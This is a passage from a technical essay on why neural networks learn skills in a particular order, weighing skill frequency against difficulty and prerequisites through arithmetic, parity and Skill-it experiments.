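| A | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 1% | 1 | 100 |

A is ten times as common as B, but the model takes ten times as long to learn A because learning it takes a hundred times as many examples.

### Arithmetic problems of ten lengths

Wang and colleagues first trained a model on equal numbers of arithmetic problems of all ten lengths, before changing the mixture as described in the previous section. A problem's length is the number of operations in it. Allen-Zhu designed the task, called Mano, in a later part of *Physics of Language Models* to test whether models can calculate without writing out intermediate steps. Each operator comes before the numbers it applies to, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the result by 23. For example, "+ × 4 5 − 9 2" means (4 × 5) + (9 − 2), which is 27, so the answer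 is 4.

The model, an 8-layer transformer, trained on 51.2 million problems. The loss covered only the final answer, so the model got no direct feedback on intermediate results. It learned the problems in strict order of length, from one operation to ten, and the longest were still much harder for it at the end of training. Each length made up a tenth of the data, so length frequency can't explain this order.

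However, each short problem appeared more often than each long one, because there are far fewer possible short problems. A problem of length 1 has one of three operators and two numbers from 0 to 22, which gives 3 × 23 × 23 = 1,587 possibilities. Longer problems also differ in how the operations nest inside one another.

| Length | Possible problems | Average appearances of each | Ways to nest the operations | Average examples of each nesting |
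|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,587 | 3,200 | 1 | 5.1 million |
| 2 | 219,006 | 23 | 2 | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 38 million | 0.14 | 5 | 1 million |
| 10 | about 10^24 | almost 0 | 16,796 | 300 |

The model could have memorized the answers to all the problems of length 1 and perhaps many of length 2, which may be why it learned those lengths first. But memorization can't explain the order from length 4 to length 10, because hardly any problem of those lengths repeats.

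The last column is a bigger problem for the claim that frequency was equal. Frequency would predict the observed order if the model had to learn each way of nesting the operations separately, but not if it learned one general method for nested problems. Researchers could test this by using a single nesting for each length, such as a chain in which every operation applies to the result of the one before. The lengths would then be equally frequent by this count too.

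### Why parity gets harder with more bits

In the original test of the quantization model, a network had to find three relevant bits for each subtask and compute their parity, meaning whether an odd number of them were on. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) instead varied the number of relevant bits. They trained each network on only one parity task, so the task's frequency was always 100%.

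Finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy, so a network has to find the whole set. Among 30 bits there are 435 possible pairs, 4,060 sets of three and 27,405 sets of four. Theorists have proved that for a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent with some noise, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as the total number of bits raised to a power proportional to the number of relevant bits.

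Neural networks came close to this limit. Barak and colleagues tried strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant bits. Many kinds of network solved every combination within 100,000 steps, and learning time rose steeply with the number of relevant bits. If learning time were proportional to the number of possible sets, a network would need to see a four-bit parity in a 30-bit string 63 times as often as a two-bit parity to learn both at the same time.

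Each answer provides up to one bit of information, so about 15 examples could in principle single out one set among 27,405. The network needs far more because finding the right set takes so much computation. The amount of information in a skill is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for a calculation, although it is a reasonable one for a birth date.

None of the networks found the answer unusually early by luck, so they were not searching at random. According to the researchers' analysis, the gradient slightly distinguishes the relevant bits from the others at the start of training, and this signal gradually strengthens while accuracy stays at chance. The acquisition time of a parity task therefore marks the end of a long period of learning that doesn't show up in accuracy.

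### Prerequisites as a saving in data

Difficulty can also depend on what else a model learns. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They borrowed the idea of a learning hierarchy from education research and drew it as a graph, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the skill it helps. Skill A gets an arrow to skill B if training on an equal mixture of A and B teaches B with no more data in total than training on B alone. This test is demanding because only half of the mixture is examples of B.

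Some skills pass this test easily. In one task, a model reads a chain of statements that each define a letter by an earlier one, such as "y = not r", and gives the value of one letter. Chen and colleagues used a 125-million-parameter model already trained on ordinary text. When they trained it equally on the first three letters of the chain, it reached a target loss on the third in 35.9% fewer steps than when they trained it only on the third. Because only a third of the examples in the mixed training were of the third letter, it needed about a fifth as many of them.

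They found a similar effect with real text. Training on an equal mix of four tasks (writing questions and answering questions, each in Spanish and English) gave a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than training on that task alone, even though the mix contained a quarter as many examples of it.

A skill can help with another without being logically necessary for it. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit of the answer in 32% fewer steps when it also trained on the tens digit, even though the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens digit. The graph also depends heavily on how researchers divide the data into skills. Dividing one dataset by type of instruction produced 97.4% of all possible arrows, while dividing a collection of legal texts by source produced 3.9%.

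These experiments measured how much data a model needed to learn a chosen skill after it had already been through ordinary training. They don't show the order in which a model learns the skills from scratch.

### Help from easier tasks

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues tested for prerequisites while keeping frequency equal. They trained a small network to compute three parities for every 32-bit string: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 to 4 together. The network made rapid progress on the four-bit parity only after it had mastered both two-bit parities.

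This could mean that the network built the longer parity from the shorter ones, but a four-bit parity is also harder, so the network should learn it last anyway. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which was just as long and just as frequent but had nothing in common with the other tasks. The network took much longer to learn it. Being a composite had therefore made the original task easier. The network may have reused the shorter parities, or it may have learned from them which bits to use.

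Liu and colleagues describe such cases with a simple model of competition between skills. Let u_i be the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, which falls from 1 to 0, and let p_i be the skill's frequency. The speed of learning is

du_i/dt = −η · p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N₀).

Here η is a constant learning speed and N₀ represents wasted effort. Each skill's share of the available learning is proportional to its frequency and to how much of it is left to learn. If all skills are equally frequent, the network learns them together. If each skill is much more common than the next and no effort is wasted, the network learns them one at a time, as in the Domino model described earlier.

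To model prerequisites, the researchers multiply a skill's learning speed by a factor meant to stay small until the network has learned whatever the skill depends on. In one simulation, three skills form a chain in which the rarest must be learned first and the most common last. The network learns them in that order, the reverse of what frequency predicts. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions, so it illustrates the effect of prerequisites but isn't evidence that language models have such chains.

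The model also gives a measure of difficulty. To match the network's slow start on the unrelated four-bit parity, Liu and colleagues had to set the task's frequency in the model to 0.0045 instead of its true value of 1, then raise it to 0.08 after step 2,000. The network learned the task as if it were about 220 times rarer at first, and about 12 times rarer later. Because this factor changed during training, dividing a fixed difficulty by frequency, as in the example of skills A and B, is only a rough approximation.

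### A common skill without its parts

A stronger test is to remove the parts from the training data. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, did this with a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The input has four control bits and 64 random bits, and each control bit is assigned its own four random bits. The network must give the parity of those four bits if one control bit is on, or of all 16 assigned bits if all four are on, which is also the parity of the four smaller answers.

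They trained 40 networks on each of two datasets, for up to 2 billion examples:

| Training data | Share of composite examples | Networks that learned the composite |
|---|---|---|
| The four parts and the composite | 20% | 27 of 40 |
| The composite only | 100% | 0 of 40 |

Making the composite five times as common prevented the networks from learning it. At the original frequency, most of the networks that learned it needed at most 200 million examples, about 40 million of them composite. The networks trained at the higher frequency still hadn't learned it after 50 times as many composite examples.

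The parts matter so much because there are far fewer possible small sets than large ones. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four small parities only needs to combine their four values.

These networks had two hidden layers, so they could compute the parts in one and combine them in the next. Networks with a single hidden layer can't reuse intermediate results this way, yet 19 of 40 still learned the composite when the parts were in the data. They were slower than the deeper networks but did better than those trained on the composite alone. The parts therefore had another benefit, possibly helping the networks find the 16 relevant bits.

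Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that developers can often train a specialized model on data from its own field. Parity is an extreme case because partial progress doesn't improve a network's predictions. In most language tasks, a model can usually predict a little better before it has learned the whole skill.

### Why frequency usually predicts the same order

In natural text, frequency and prerequisites usually predict the same learning order because the parts of a composite skill tend to be at least as common as the composite. In one collection of language tasks that Chen and colleagues used, 5% of the data involves Spanish and 4% involves writing questions, but only 0.2% involves writing questions in Spanish. If a model learned to write questions in Spanish last, frequency, difficulty and prerequisites would explain the result equally well.

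Giving every task an equal share of the data doesn't fully equalize how often each skill is used. When the five parity tasks each made up 20% of the examples, each small parity was used in both its own task and the composite, which together made up 40% of the examples. The parts were therefore twice as common as the composite by use frequency. The same applies to the three parities of Liu and colleagues. Both kinds of network learned the parts first, but this isn't evidence against the frequency hypothesis.

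Frequency does not as easily explain why the networks trained only on the composite failed. Every example now required all four parts, so by a simple count their frequency rose from 40% to 100%. If frequency predicted learning order, the networks should have learned the parts sooner.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that use frequency counts only the cases where a skill improves prediction. In the composite-only data, knowing one small parity does not improve prediction until the network has learned the other three, so its use frequency is zero until then. This reading of the definition is fair, but counting examples in the corpus cannot measure a frequency that depends on the network's progress.

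### Making the composite more common than its parts

A mixture between these two extremes would test the order directly. Suppose the composite made up 96% of the examples and each part 1%. If the number of examples per task determines the order, the network should learn the composite first. If the parts are prerequisites, it should learn them first despite their rarity, and the composite soon afterwards. In that case, cutting each part to 0.5% should delay the composite, even though the composite becomes slightly more common.

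A network could in theory learn the 16-bit parity without computing the four smaller ones. The task in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) rules this out by combining small parities in a tree through NAND, an operation that gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. Moving a parity to another level of the tree generally changes the answer, so the whole tree can't be reduced to one long parity. The tasks in the tree also differ in frequency, so researchers could make the composites common and their parts rare.

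A language version could use an artificial corpus with many capitalized "-ing" forms, such as "RUNNING", but few lower-case "-ing" forms and few other capitalized words. The corpus would need many different verbs, and the test would have to use new ones, since a model could otherwise memorize each form as a whole. In the study of 91 tasks, models learned some composites before one of their components, but the study did not control how common the components were.

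Changing one frequency at a time would also help to explain why a skill B follows a skill A. Liu and colleagues note that both unequal frequencies and prerequisites can make a network start one task just as it finishes another, so the learning curves alone can't settle the matter. The explanations make different predictions if the amounts of all other training data stay the same:

| Why B comes after A | If B becomes twice as common | If A becomes twice as common |
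|---|---|---|
| B is rarer, and learning time is proportional to 1/p | B takes half as long | No effect on B |
| B is rarer, and the network learns one skill at a time (Domino model) | No effect, unless B overtakes A | No effect on B |
| A is a prerequisite for B | Little effect while B waits for A | B comes sooner |

### Whether difficulty averages out

The best defense of the frequency hypothesis accepts that difficulty matters for individual skills but holds that it averages out over many of them. Taking logarithms of the formula for learning time gives

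log(time) = log(difficulty) − log(frequency).

If difficulty is unrelated to frequency, it only adds scatter around the trend. The amount of scatter depends on how widely difficulty varies compared with frequency. The table assumes that frequencies typically vary by a factor of 10 (a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale) and that the logarithms of difficulty and frequency each follow a bell curve.

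| Typical variation in difficulty | Variance explained by frequency | Chance that a skill 10 times rarer comes first | Chance that a skill 100 times rarer comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 81% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Factor of 10 | 50% | 24% | 8% |
| Factor of 100 | 20% | 36% | 24% |

Prerequisites should disturb the trend even less, because the parts of most skills appear more often than the skills themselves and so would be learned first anyway. A composite skill is learned later than its frequency predicts only if one of its parts is unusually hard or rarely useful on its own.

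The argument that difficulty averages out is probably stronger for words and simple facts than for calculations with many steps. In Picozzi's experiments with artificial facts, those that needed a longer context took 1.75 to 4.3 times as long to learn, which is a small difference compared with the range of frequencies in a corpus. For parity, going from two relevant bits to four could matter as much as a 63-fold difference in frequency, and no network learned the 16-bit version without its parts. Studies that leave out skills a model never learns will also underestimate how much difficulty varies.

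Averaging over many skills doesn't cancel out differences in difficulty if difficulty and frequency are correlated. Suppose that skills ten times rarer are also three times harder on average. Learning time then grows 30-fold for every tenfold drop in frequency, and a regression on frequency alone attributes both effects to frequency. Such a regression could also understate the effect of frequency, because some broad skills, such as combining information across a long passage, may be both common and hard.

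To test the defense, researchers could train models on many tasks at one fixed frequency to measure each task's difficulty, then count how often ordinary text requires each task. The defense would gain support if difficulty varied much less than frequency, if the two were unrelated, and if frequency still predicted when a model trained on ordinary text learns each task after controlling for difficulty. It would fail if difficulty varied as widely as frequency, or if frequency added little to a prediction based on difficulty.

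The arithmetic task allows a test that needs less compute. If problems of length 6 take five times as long to learn as problems of length 3 when both are equally common, the model should learn the length-6 problems first when they are 20 times as common. If it still learned the shorter problems first, difficulty alone could not explain the order, and the shorter problems would probably be prerequisites for the longer ones.
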